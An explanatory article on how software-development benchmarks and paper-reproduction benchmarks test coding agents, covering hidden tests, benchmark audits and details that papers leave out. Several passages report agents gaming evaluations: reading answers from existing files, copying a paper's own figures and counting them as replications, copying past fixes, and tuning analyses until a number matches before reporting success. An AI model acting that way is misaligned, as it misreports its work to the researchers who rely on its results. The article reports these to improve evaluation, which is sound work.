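# Software-development benchmarks and paper-reproduction tasks: how they differ as tests of coding agents

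## What is a coding agent given, and what must it deliver, in each kind of task?

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to write, run and edit code over many steps. A user describes a job in ordinary language, and the agent reads files, changes them, runs the result, reads the error messages and tries again until it submits something. Programmers already use such agents for everyday software. Researchers have also begun to give them scientific papers and ask them to write the code that a paper describes and regenerate its results. Both jobs end in a folder of code, but whether skill at one implies skill at the other depends largely on what the agent is given, what it must deliver and how its success is judged.

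A coding agent consists of a language model, called its backbone model, and a scaffold (or harness), an ordinary program that gives the model the task, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. A scaffold can be very simple. In the one described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a research institute's account of its own runs of a popular coding test, the model has a command line and a couple of file editors. It takes one action at a time, sees the output and is told how much of its text allowance remains. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that develops the Claude models, points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and scaffold together. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect the result. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on the same 39 tasks in two scaffolds, and it solved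 95% of them in one and 51% in the other.

A repository holds a project's files, including source code, settings, documentation and usually some tests. A specification states what the code must do, so that someone can check the code against it. A test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Specification and test can match closely, as in a task from *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) to build a reader for TOML, a file format for program settings. The specification requires that users can supply their own rule for converting decimal numbers without affecting whole numbers. It also fixes the name and arguments of the function through which they do this. The test supplies a converter for exact decimals, then checks that the text "0.1" comes back as exactly 0.1 and that whole numbers bypass the converter. Engineers are therefore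 unlikely to disagree about whether a given program has the feature, even if they disagree about whether it is worth having.

Much of what people want from code is hard to check this way. The usual substitute is a judge model, a language model used to decide whether a submission meets a requirement written in prose. Anthropic says such graders are flexible on open-ended work, but warns that their verdicts vary between runs and need to be calibrated against human graders.

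### Four tasks

The benchmarks (standardised tests) in this area set four kinds of task.

| Task | The agent receives | The agent delivers | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing or extending an existing program | A working repository and a description of a fault or missing feature | Changes to that repository | Tests that run on the changed code |
| Building a program from a written specification | A specification and an empty folder, with the programming tools installed | A complete repository | Hidden tests of the program's behaviour |
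| Rerunning released research code | The authors' code and data, often with a short instruction file | The results that the code produces | Agreement with an earlier successful run of the same code |
| Paper reproduction | The paper, sometimes with data or clarifications, but no authors' code | New code and the results it generates | A list of requirements that a judge model applies, or agreement with a published result, backed by a record of the run |

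The most familiar kind of task is repair. In SWE-bench Verified, as Epoch AI describes it, the agent gets a real open-source Python project and a user's report of a problem, and unit tests (tests of small parts of a program) are used to check whether its fix works. The project's developers have already made the hard structural decisions.

An agent building from a specification doesn't have that support. Yang and colleagues give it an empty workspace, a document describing the required behaviour, and a second document fixing the names and formats users need to access that behaviour. The agent chooses its own architecture and algorithms. It cannot reach code-hosting sites or install the existing program on which the specification is based. When it submits, the benchmark copies its work into a fresh container (an isolated computing environment) without network access and runs tests the agent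 has never seen. If any test fails, the agent scores zero. The specifications are unusually good. Language models derive them from existing programs, and a task enters the benchmark only after a reference implementation passes every test and deliberately broken versions fail. The benchmark's makers therefore know before any agent starts that the task is possible and that the tests can distinguish working programs from broken ones.

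In a rerunning task, the agent is given research code that already exists. In the hardest version of *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), it has to install the right software libraries, find the right command, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as a model's accuracy at a certain point in training. The graders ran each paper's code three times and accept answers within the range those runs predict. They do not compare answers with the number printed in the paper, so an agent that faithfully reran the code would get full marks even if the paper had misreported the result.

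In paper reproduction, the agent starts without existing code. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives it a machine-learning paper and an addendum of clarifications from the paper's authors, and forbids it to look at their code. The benchmark's makers included the addendum because they did not think the paper alone was enough. The agent must deliver a repository with a single script that regenerates the paper's results. The benchmark then runs that script on a fresh machine, a step known here as a clean replay, so that graders can tell results the code produces from results the agent wrote into a file. A judge model grades the outcome against a rubric, which is a weighted tree of requirements. The agent never sees the rubric, so it has to work out from the paper what to reproduce.

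Rerunning and reproduction differ more in degree than in kind. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorted 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, by what their authors had released. A third came with code, data and trained weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so an agent only needs to run them. Another 44% lacked the weights, so the agent has to train the model again. For 13% there was no code, so the agent has to implement the method from the text. All three tasks are casually called "reproducing a paper", so a success rate means little without knowing which one it refers to.

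Salunkhe and colleagues also point out that repair benchmarks set the objective, the computing environment and the means of checking before the agent begins. In reproduction, the agent may have to work out which experiment would establish the paper's claim, and then build an environment to run it in. Their own benchmark does set one target number per paper in advance, but withholds the experimental settings that go with it.

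### Running, faithful, matching

People who say that an agent "got the code working" may mean that the code runs to completion and produces output, that it faithfully implements the method the paper describes, or that its numbers or figures match the published ones within some tolerance. Each can be true without the others, so it makes sense that Starace and colleagues grade roughly these three things separately.

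Code can run without faithfully reproducing a paper. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes repositories that load without error, pass quick checks and even produce plausible results, but use an off-the-shelf training loop instead of the algorithm from the paper being reproduced. The substitution doesn't cause a crash because the code is valid, but the repository runs a different experiment.

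An agent may also write the method correctly but fail to execute it properly in its final script. Starace and colleagues allow partial credit for such code, but say that nobody can fully establish whether code is correct without running it.

Code can run, follow the paper faithfully, and still produce different numbers. One of the targets in *RECLAIM* is a paper on SharpZO, a method for adapting a model that links images and text. The paper reports 79.42% accuracy on a standard image collection after training on 16 labelled examples per category. An agent that implements the method exactly as described but draws a different 16 examples could get a result some way from the published figure without having made a mistake. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) notes that the choice of data, the random starting point and details of the implementation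 can all change a result while the described algorithm stays the same. A paper's materials may not include the sampled training data or the random seeds, which are the numbers needed to repeat the same random draws.

An agent can match a paper's results using the wrong method, or without doing the analysis at all. The grading rules in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) give no credit for a correct number if the analysis behind it conflicts with the paper's, for example in which people it includes or which denominator it uses. Two errors can cancel, and a wrong denominator can happen to produce the right percentage. Hans and Bilionis report that an agent working from a simple prompt may count figures copied from the paper's own source files as successful replications. Nadgir and colleagues found that 20 of the hardest CORE-Bench tasks, in their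 original version, allowed shortcuts such as reading the answer from a file that already contained it.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that carry out research, notes that an agent that only wrote plausible code and one that regenerated a paper's number can leave identical files, so only the record of the run distinguishes them. Of the systems surveyed, 83% have released code, but only 38% have released random seeds and execution records.

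For most ordinary software, the distinction between faithful and matching hardly arises. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) recommends that a specification describe what a program does, not how it does it. If the TOML reader returns the right values for every input, it does not matter which algorithm it used. In a methods paper, however, the technique is often the whole contribution. An agent that reaches the published accuracy with a different technique may have done something useful, but it has produced no evidence about the one in the paper.

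### A document to build from and a document to persuade

These differences arise because engineers write a specification so that somebody can build from it, while researchers write a paper to inform and convince readers. *Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) says that the motivation and persuasive narrative in a paper help a human reader but are noise, or worse, ambiguity, to someone who has to write the program. Before writing any code, the system it describes turns the paper into something closer to a specification, with a plan, a list of files and a settings file. The complaint is older than coding agents. Buckheit and Donoho, quoted by Siegel and colleagues, wrote in 1995 that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", and that the scholarship itself is the software and the full instructions that generated the figures.

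The thesis to test is that this difference in purpose makes paper reproduction a different kind of test, so that success at software development is a poor guide to success at reproduction. Hu and colleagues add that a paper specifies much of the task explicitly, including algorithms, metrics and evaluation procedures. The rest of the specification is in the default settings of software libraries, the code of earlier papers and the conventions of the field. When a paper refers to the "standard" way of preparing the data, for example, the exact procedure may exist only in somebody's repository.

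Monperrus considers a specification good if two independent builders working from it produce software with the same observable behaviour, and ambiguous wherever their results differ. As a demonstration, an existing agent built a new coding agent from a 926-word specification, and the new agent then built a working version of itself from the same text.

Hans and Bilionis ran an agent twelve times across four papers in scientific machine learning, without the authors' code. Every run finished, and the agent matched all 158 results it had set out to reproduce. But the runs differed in how they divided a paper into results, how close the numbers came to the published ones, and the rules for accepting a match. The perfect score should be interpreted cautiously because the agent chose both the list of results and the criterion for each. Still, it is evidence against any claim that papers are too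 vague to build from at all. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its agents reconstructed a large share of published social-science results without the original code. Many of the remaining discrepancies came from missing or ambiguous details in the papers, such as how the authors had coded a variable or filtered the data, as the thesis would lead one to expect.

Real software specifications are often vague too. Anthropic remarks that two engineers can read the same one and come away with different ideas about unusual cases. Benchmark specifications are tidier because their makers check and revise them, so part of their contrast with papers comes from this extra checking. Vague wording also cannot be the only obstacle to reproducing a paper. Salunkhe and colleagues found that all four agents they tested failed on most papers even when code, data and weights were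 available. If missing detail were the main problem, supplying it should close most of the gap. Where it does not, the explanation must lie in the agents, the computing environment or the length of the work.

In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI across the research process, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) caution that high scores on standard software benchmarks do not directly imply readiness for research code. A high score is good evidence that an agent can reach a goal that someone else has defined and can check, but research rarely comes with hidden tests. Siegel and colleagues point out that even a new idea usually requires reproducing older methods for comparison. If the agent builds a weakened version of a rival method, the new method looks better than it is, and no error message appears. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, both Anthropic and OpenAI report that their researchers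 increasingly leave running experiments to agents and keep for themselves the job of judging which results to trust. To do so, they need to know whether the code behind a result carried out the intended method, and a score for repairing or building software is weak evidence of that.

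## How do software-development benchmarks decide that code is correct?

Most software benchmarks count code as correct if it passes a set of tests that the agent never sees. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to whole repositories, using records from open-source projects on GitHub, a site for sharing and discussing code. Users of a project post issues, which report a fault or request a feature. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The project's maintainers discuss the change and merge it if they are satisfied.

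Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, which suggested that the contributor had written a test for the fix. For each one, they added only the new tests to the project as it stood before the fix and ran them, then applied the rest of the fix and ran them again. At least one test had to fail the first time and pass the second, which left 2,294 tasks.

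The agent receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the repository from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines of code. It sees neither the tests nor the accepted fix. Once the agent has finished, the benchmark applies the agent's changes and runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the accepted fix and passed after it, so they check that the fault is gone. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, so they check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

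OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example of a hidden test that works well. A user reports that a function in SymPy, a library for algebra, crashes when given the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The hidden test gives the function exactly that text and checks the answer, so any correct repair will pass, however the agent writes it.

But the contributors who wrote these tests were checking their own fixes, and had no reason to make the tests fair to other people's fixes. In another task, a user notices that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignores an option called "copy", and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test requires the library to warn users that it will drop the option, using the exact wording the developers settled on while discussing the pull request. The agent cannot see that discussion, so it would have to guess the wording.

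### Building a whole program from a specification

Benchmark makers can avoid some of this by preparing the specification and the tests together. In Zero2Repo, the build-from-scratch benchmark of Yang and colleagues, the specification covers normal use, boundary conditions and failures for each feature. The original project's tests often rely on its internal functions or file layout, so language models rewrite them to use only names given in the specification. Reviewers look for gaps in the specification and for tests that impose unstated constraints. If they find a defect, the task is revised and checked again.

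With this preparation, the best agents do well. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved 15 of the 17 tasks. On the other two, it passed 505 of 507 and 308 of 320 hidden tests. Across all 18 combinations of model and scaffold, agents submitted a program that failed at least one test in 121 runs, and 95 of those programs passed at least 90% of their tests. Another 51 runs got no complete verdict, mostly because the agent ran out of time or never submitted. A score of zero can therefore mean that the program missed one rule or that the agent submitted no program. Yang and colleagues chose the first 11 projects because they were well known, so agents would probably score lower on unfamiliar ones.

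*ProgramBench* (2026) deals with missing detail differently. The agent gets a program's documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but whose code it cannot read, and it has to write a new program that behaves the same way. If the documentation doesn't cover an unusual input, the agent can try that input on the original. The 200 programs include SQLite, a widely used database, and have 248,853 hidden tests in total, according to *SpecFirst* (2026). *ProgramBench* also checked for hidden tests that used a command option missing from the documentation, and found none in any of the 200 tasks.

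An agent has no such help in *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where it must rebuild a Python library from a single written document and then pass the original project's tests. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), which uses both benchmarks, describes the document-only arrangement as typical of real development. The agent also depends more on the document in this arrangement, because it can't look up anything the document's writers left out.

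### Auditing the hidden tests

OpenAI has checked the SWE-bench family three times. In 2024, it had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the original tasks. Three people reviewed each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them raised a serious objection. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. After removing 68.3% of the tasks for these or other reasons, OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of those that remained. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Agents' scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

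By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had reached about 80% and were rising slowly. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, February 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the tasks.

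The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected 138 tasks that a model tended to fail. But 59.4% of those is 82 tasks, so about 16% of SWE-bench Verified would be faulty even if all the other tasks were sound.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". The issue never mentions that name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check its work. In a further 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue did not describe. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three separate issues, but the agent received the text of only one and had to pass the tests for all three.

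OpenAI also found that models could remember the answers. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and each model reproduced the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. This isn't surprising, because SWE-bench draws on public code, which developers also use to train their models. Remembering the answer matters more when a task is also underspecified. In a task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. An equally skilled model that had never seen Django's release notes would probably have failed. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

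Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent both problems in *SWE-Bench Pro*. To make memorisation less likely, they used private code bought from start-ups and public code whose licences discourage companies from training on it. To make the tasks clearer, they had people add a list of requirements to each issue and, where necessary, the names of the functions the tests call. The writers worked from the tests, so if a test checks for an exact error message, the requirements include it. One task asks the agent to make Open Library, an online catalogue of books, look up missing details on Google Books. The requirements give the new function's name and specify that the program should log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one match.

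This was not enough. On the 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and later in 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents then investigated each one inside its repository, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public set). Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and this review classed 249 as broken (34.1% of the set). Neither review covered tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts would miss any faults there.

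OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant reports auditing the entire set and finding 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. This estimate is lower but still large for a benchmark that people had used to compare models a few percentage points apart.

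OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

- **Overly strict tests** require details of the implementation that the prompt does not specify, as in the Pylint task.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions an Open Library task whose description asked for one space where the hidden test expected two.

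Low-coverage tests make agents look better than they are, whereas the other faults mostly make them look worse, and these errors need not cancel out. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks, but OpenAI's agents and researcher left only 531 tasks unflagged, so it must have passed at least 56 that they considered broken. It might have submitted incomplete work that weak tests accepted, guessed an unstated detail, or remembered the fix. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026. According to The Decoder, it did so because models had copied solutions from the projects' own records of past changes.

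### What developers report now

The leading developers have moved from SWE-bench to other benchmarks. The table gives the coding results that Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI in *GPT-6 Astra* and Google DeepMind for Gemini 4, none of which come from a version of SWE-bench.

| Developer and model | Coding benchmarks reported, with scores |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierCode 2.0 (49.1%), FrontierSWE v2 (69.9%) |
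| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.9%), DeepSWE v1.1 (74.1%), FrontierCode 1.1 Main (53.3%) |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Carbon | SWE-sweep (9.6%), FrontierSWE 2 (61.2%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (65.2%) |

Several of these benchmarks respond to faults in the SWE-bench family. DeepSWE's makers wrote its 113 tasks from scratch, so the project's history contains no accepted fix that a model could have memorised. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's hand-written checking programs test observable behaviour and do not require a specific implementation. FrontierSWE tests agents on much longer jobs. Its current version has 34 tasks, each with a 20-hour limit. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* gives the example of rewriting Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, in the programming language Zig.

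FrontierCode measures whether a maintainer would accept the code, as well as whether it passes tests. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). They combined tests with checks on style and on whether the agent had made unnecessary changes, and a language model applies some of these checks. In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. A user would see the same text, so hidden tests of behaviour alone would miss the problem. The solution still fails, because a later change to where the function sends its output would split the warning in two.

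### Missing detail as a defect and as part of the task

Most of these benchmarks treat a missing requirement as a flaw in the task. The reviewers in 2024 judged whether each issue was "underspecified and hence unfair to be testing on", and OpenAI discarded the tasks that failed this check. Deng and colleagues kept vague issues but added what was missing. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), which asks agents to write tests from a specification, automates the repair. Agents try to work from a draft specification, and the benchmark's makers rewrite the draft when they trace an error to it.

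Resolving ambiguities in advance makes sense for a benchmark of programming skill. If an issue has two reasonable readings and the tests accept only one, a failure is weak evidence about the agent's skill. But the resulting score measures how agents perform after someone else has resolved the ambiguities. Deng and colleagues describe their evaluation as a test of implementing a change from detailed instructions, not of resolving ambiguity.

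Deng and colleagues also measured how much the added detail helps. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the requirements and function names, but 8.4% with only the problem statement. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. About two-thirds of each score therefore depended on details that people had added after reading the tests. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid but different solutions, which probably explains much of it. But some of the requirements supply facts the agent would not otherwise know, such as the web address that Open Library uses to fetch book records, so without them the agents may also have built the wrong thing. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and newer models may lose less.

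In paper reproduction, the paper isn't revised to fill in missing details, so the agent has to notice that a setting is missing, look for it elsewhere or choose a value, and decide whether the choice could affect the result. A high score on SWE-bench Verified or Zero2Repo is little evidence that an agent can do this, because the designers of both benchmarks tried to remove the need for it.

Real software work has gaps too, since the issues on GitHub were never meant to be complete instructions. OpenAI points out that programmers wrote them for human collaboration, often as part of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. But a developer who is unsure can ask. Agents in products can ask too, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. In the benchmarks described here, the agent has nobody to ask. Yang and colleagues mention one benchmark,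 SWE-Together, that includes a simulated user, but an agent's ability to solve its tasks then depends on how accurately the simulation conveys what the original user wanted.

The objection is largely right. Developers can also read the surrounding code, and repair benchmarks leave that in. When OpenAI's agents investigated SWE-Bench Pro, they had to distinguish real underspecification from ambiguity that a coding agent could resolve by reading nearby code. So a repair task can require an agent to fill gaps if the repository contains the answer. FrontierCode deliberately requires more of this. Lu and colleagues think that older benchmarks give too much guidance, so their task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent has to infer what the maintainer wants. To keep this fair on complex tasks, a language model adjusts the tests to fit the function names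 and wording that the agent chose.

The contrast comes partly from how people build the benchmarks. A software benchmark can leave details unspecified, and a reproduction benchmark can supply some of the details a paper omits, as PaperBench does. The activities differ more in how easily someone can check a guess. A developer can show the client a working version, and an agent in ProgramBench can run the original program on any input it likes. An agent that has only a paper can compare its results with the published numbers, but if they differ, it can't tell from the numbers which of its guesses was wrong, or whether any of them was.

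## What do research papers leave out that working code needs?

A sentence can look complete to a reader and still leave a programmer with a lot to decide. This one is a constructed example, in the style of a machine-learning paper's methods section:

> We train with AdamW at a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, using linear warm-up and cosine decay, and minimise the mean cross-entropy loss on each batch.

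Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and AdamW is a common rule for calculating each step. The learning rate scales the steps, and here it rises in a straight line (the warm-up) and then falls along a curve. Cross-entropy is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct next token (a word or part of a word). The sentence would seem normal to an experienced reader, but anyone implementing it in code still has to make at least six decisions.

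| Open choice | One plausible value | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the warm-up | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
| Learning rate at the end of the decay | Zero | A tenth of the peak |
| Strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Weights that shrink | All of them | All except biases (constants that the model adds) |
| Tokens that count towards the loss | Every token | Only those in the answer, not the prompt |
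| Axis of normalisation (what the program averages over) | All the tokens in the batch at once | The tokens within each text, then the texts |

With two values each, the six choices allow 2⁶ = 64 different programs, all of which would run and fit the sentence. Many would probably give similar results, but a reader can't tell from the sentence which choices matter.

The axis of normalisation changes what the model learns. Suppose a batch contains one text of two tokens and one of eight. If the program averages the loss over all ten tokens, every token has the same influence, and the long text has 80% of the total. If it averages within each text first, the two texts have equal influence, and a token in the short text counts four times as much as a token in the long one.

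The choice of how to average the loss has caused trouble in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three ways to average and shows that they weight long and short answers differently. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) examined five popular open-source packages for training language models with a method called PPO. All five divided the loss by the length of the response, although PPO's published objective does not. The paper argues that this division biases training according to response length. Yet *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends averaging within each response to remove length bias. An agent that looked up the usual practice could find either answer.

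### How much is missing

In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) measured how often papers leave out details that working code needs. They took the 8,921 requirements in PaperBench's rubrics for 23 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference. A language model compared each requirement with the paper's PDF and classified it as fully specified, partly specified or not specified, citing the passage it used.

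| Kind of requirement | Number | Fully specified | Partly specified | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 3,942 | 37.3% | 54.9% | 7.8% |
| Running the experiments | 4,355 | 50.5% | 47.9% | 1.6% |
| Analysing the results | 624 | 60.6% | 36.9% | 2.6% |
| All | 8,921 | 45.4% | 50.2% | 4.4% |

Papers seldom omit a subject entirely, but they often give less detail than a programmer needs. The papers were least complete about how to obtain datasets, fully specifying only 5.4% of those requirements and not addressing 25.5% of them. They fully specified only 30.0% of the requirements about evaluation, because authors often name a measure without explaining how they calculated it.

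The model also tagged each incomplete requirement with the kind of information it lacked. The most common tag, at 26.2%, was a missing hyperparameter, a setting the researchers choose, such as the length of the warm-up. Vague descriptions made up 21.9%, and details that the paper covers only by referring to another source made up 13.4%. Missing details of the code and of baselines, the older methods used for comparison, made up about 11% each.

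These percentages are shares of tags, and a requirement can have several tags. There are about 9,700 tags but only about 4,900 incomplete requirements. If no requirement has the same tag twice, roughly half of the incomplete requirements lack a hyperparameter, even though hyperparameters account for only 26.2% of tags.

The percentages are approximate for other reasons too. A language model labelled the requirements, with high confidence in only 64% of cases. "Partly specified" could mean that a paper omits a minor setting or a central step. One paper supplied 1,273 of the requirements, about a seventh of the total, though this probably matters little because the median paper fully specified 45.3% of its requirements. Liu and colleagues propose replacing papers with a package of files that agents can run, so they had a reason to look for gaps.

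Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) found similar gaps in a different field. In *ODD+LLM*, they reviewed 28 papers that simulate social behaviour with language models playing the people. They assessed whether an independent programmer could determine each detail from the paper and any code or supplement it linked to. In 77% of cases, a programmer could not fully determine the details of how the program builds a prompt and interprets the reply. The average paper left 25 choices open. Only one person rated the papers, so these figures are also approximate.

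Downes and colleagues then rebuilt one of the simulations to see what difference the choices made. Its 24 agents repeatedly pair up, choose between two letters, and score points when they match. In the baseline version, 35% of runs settled on the letter M. Changing how the program presented past rounds, kept score, paired the agents or handled unreadable replies produced shares between 30% and 55%, but with only 20 runs per version, these differences could be chance. But when Downes and colleagues ignored the original paper's instruction for each model to answer as an outside observer and not as a player, all 20 runs settled on M, about three times faster than before.

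So the choices that the main text left open made no detectable difference, and the detail that mattered was in the paper. Downes and colleagues used a different language model from the original, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, this result is a reason not to judge how hard a paper is to reproduce by counting its gaps.

### When the omitted details produce the result

In other cases, details that a paper omitted have mattered more than the method it presented. The best-known example is PPO, which was introduced in 2017 as an improvement on an older method called TRPO. Its main new idea was clipping, which limits how far a single training step can change the model's behaviour.

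Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, read the standard PPO code and found nine techniques that the PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the code rescales rewards by how much they have recently varied, caps extreme observation values, and on some tasks lowers the learning rate during training. Engstrom and colleagues then trained simulated bodies to move using each method, with and without such extras.

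| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with similar extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The extras brought TRPO close to PPO on Hopper and well past it on Humanoid. Without them, PPO did no better than TRPO on Walker2d. Engstrom and colleagues also tested PPO with the extras but no clipping, and it outscored PPO with clipping but no extras on all three tasks. They concluded that most of PPO's advantage came from the extras.

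An agent that built PPO from the paper's central description would get results like those in the second row. Its code would follow the method but fall short of the published scores, and a grader looking only at the scores might conclude that the agent had made a mistake. To match the published scores, the agent would have to add techniques that the paper barely mentions.

The problem persisted after many versions of the code became public. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, trained five public implementations of PPO on 56 games. Differences in the code were the main reason that three of them reached superhuman scores in half of their trials while the other two did so in fewer than 15%.

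Implementations of the same algorithm can differ in ways that are easy to miss. In a pilot study of DQN, Hundal and colleagues compared two libraries that both gradually reduce how often the model tries a random action, but one starts immediately and the other starts much later in training. When they repeated a published experiment with a different implementation of one algorithm, two of the three outcomes they tested reversed. They also found 23 papers that treated implementations as interchangeable, so human experts make this mistake too, even when they have the code.

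### Many analyses and one published number

It is risky to settle an open choice by trying each option and keeping the one that gives the published result. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why.

In one study, agents using two different language models separately tried to reproduce 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*, and a human expert reviewed the problems they reported. For 11 of the 13 papers, reproducing the published number from the public materials required at least one choice that the paper did not settle. One paper, for example, gives the number of simulations in its sample as 330 in the text, 1,000 in one figure and 200 in another.

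Wang and colleagues warn that some of the problems they list may come from faulty text extraction or missing supplementary files rather than errors in the papers. They also counted a paper if it had even one ambiguity, so the figure of 11 out of 13 indicates that ambiguities were common in this small sample, not that they were serious.

To see how much difference such choices can make, Wang and colleagues returned to a 2022 paper on the old stars at the heart of the Milky Way. In every run, their agents had recovered its main finding, that stars poor in heavy elements concentrate towards the centre of the galaxy. They had not recovered its figure for how widely those stars spread, which is about 2.7 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). The agents had to choose among:

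- three definitions of which stars to include
- two areas of sky, one of which leaves out the region close to the plane of the galaxy
- two treatments of parallax, the small apparent shift in a star's position that astronomers use to work out its distance: correct a known offset in the telescope's measurements, or leave it alone

This makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible analyses. Wang and colleagues fixed all 12 in advance and ran them without using the published value to choose between them. All 12 ran successfully, and their results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, with one at about 2.70.

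The original astronomers may have used a different analysis from this one, even though its result matches the published value. Twelve results spread evenly over that range would be about 0.12 kiloparsecs apart, so almost any published value within it would be within about 0.06 kiloparsecs of one of them. With more options for each choice, several analyses would probably match. Checking against a single number can rule out the analyses that miss it, but can't show which of the remaining ones was used. An agent that adjusted its choices until the number came out right would stop at the first match and report success.

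Other published figures can help rule out incorrect reproductions. A reproduction that matched the spread but used the wrong number of stars would not be the same analysis. The 2022 paper used roughly 18,000 to 20,000 stars, but following its stated method gave nearly 30,000, and Wang and colleagues couldn't work out from the paper and public data how the astronomers had arrived at their count.

The paper does give the parallax correction, which is 0.02 milliarcseconds, but the agents read the number and didn't apply it to the later calculation. A star near the galactic centre, about 8 kiloparsecs away, has a parallax of only about 0.125 milliarcseconds, so the correction changes it by 16%. An astronomer would probably have seen that the later calculation needed the correction, much as an experienced programmer might have noticed the instruction about the outside observer.

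This is one quantity from one paper. Wang and colleagues' manuscript itself has placeholders for the names of the language models, their settings and the number of runs, so readers cannot yet repeat the audit from the text.

### Why authors leave details out

Papers omit most of these details for ordinary reasons. Liu and colleagues point out that convincing a reviewer takes much less detail than running the method. Authors also have little reason to explain conventions their colleagues share, since most readers would skip the explanation. Wang and colleagues add that authors have to prioritize what is new, and that choices about filtering or calibrating data are usually not new.

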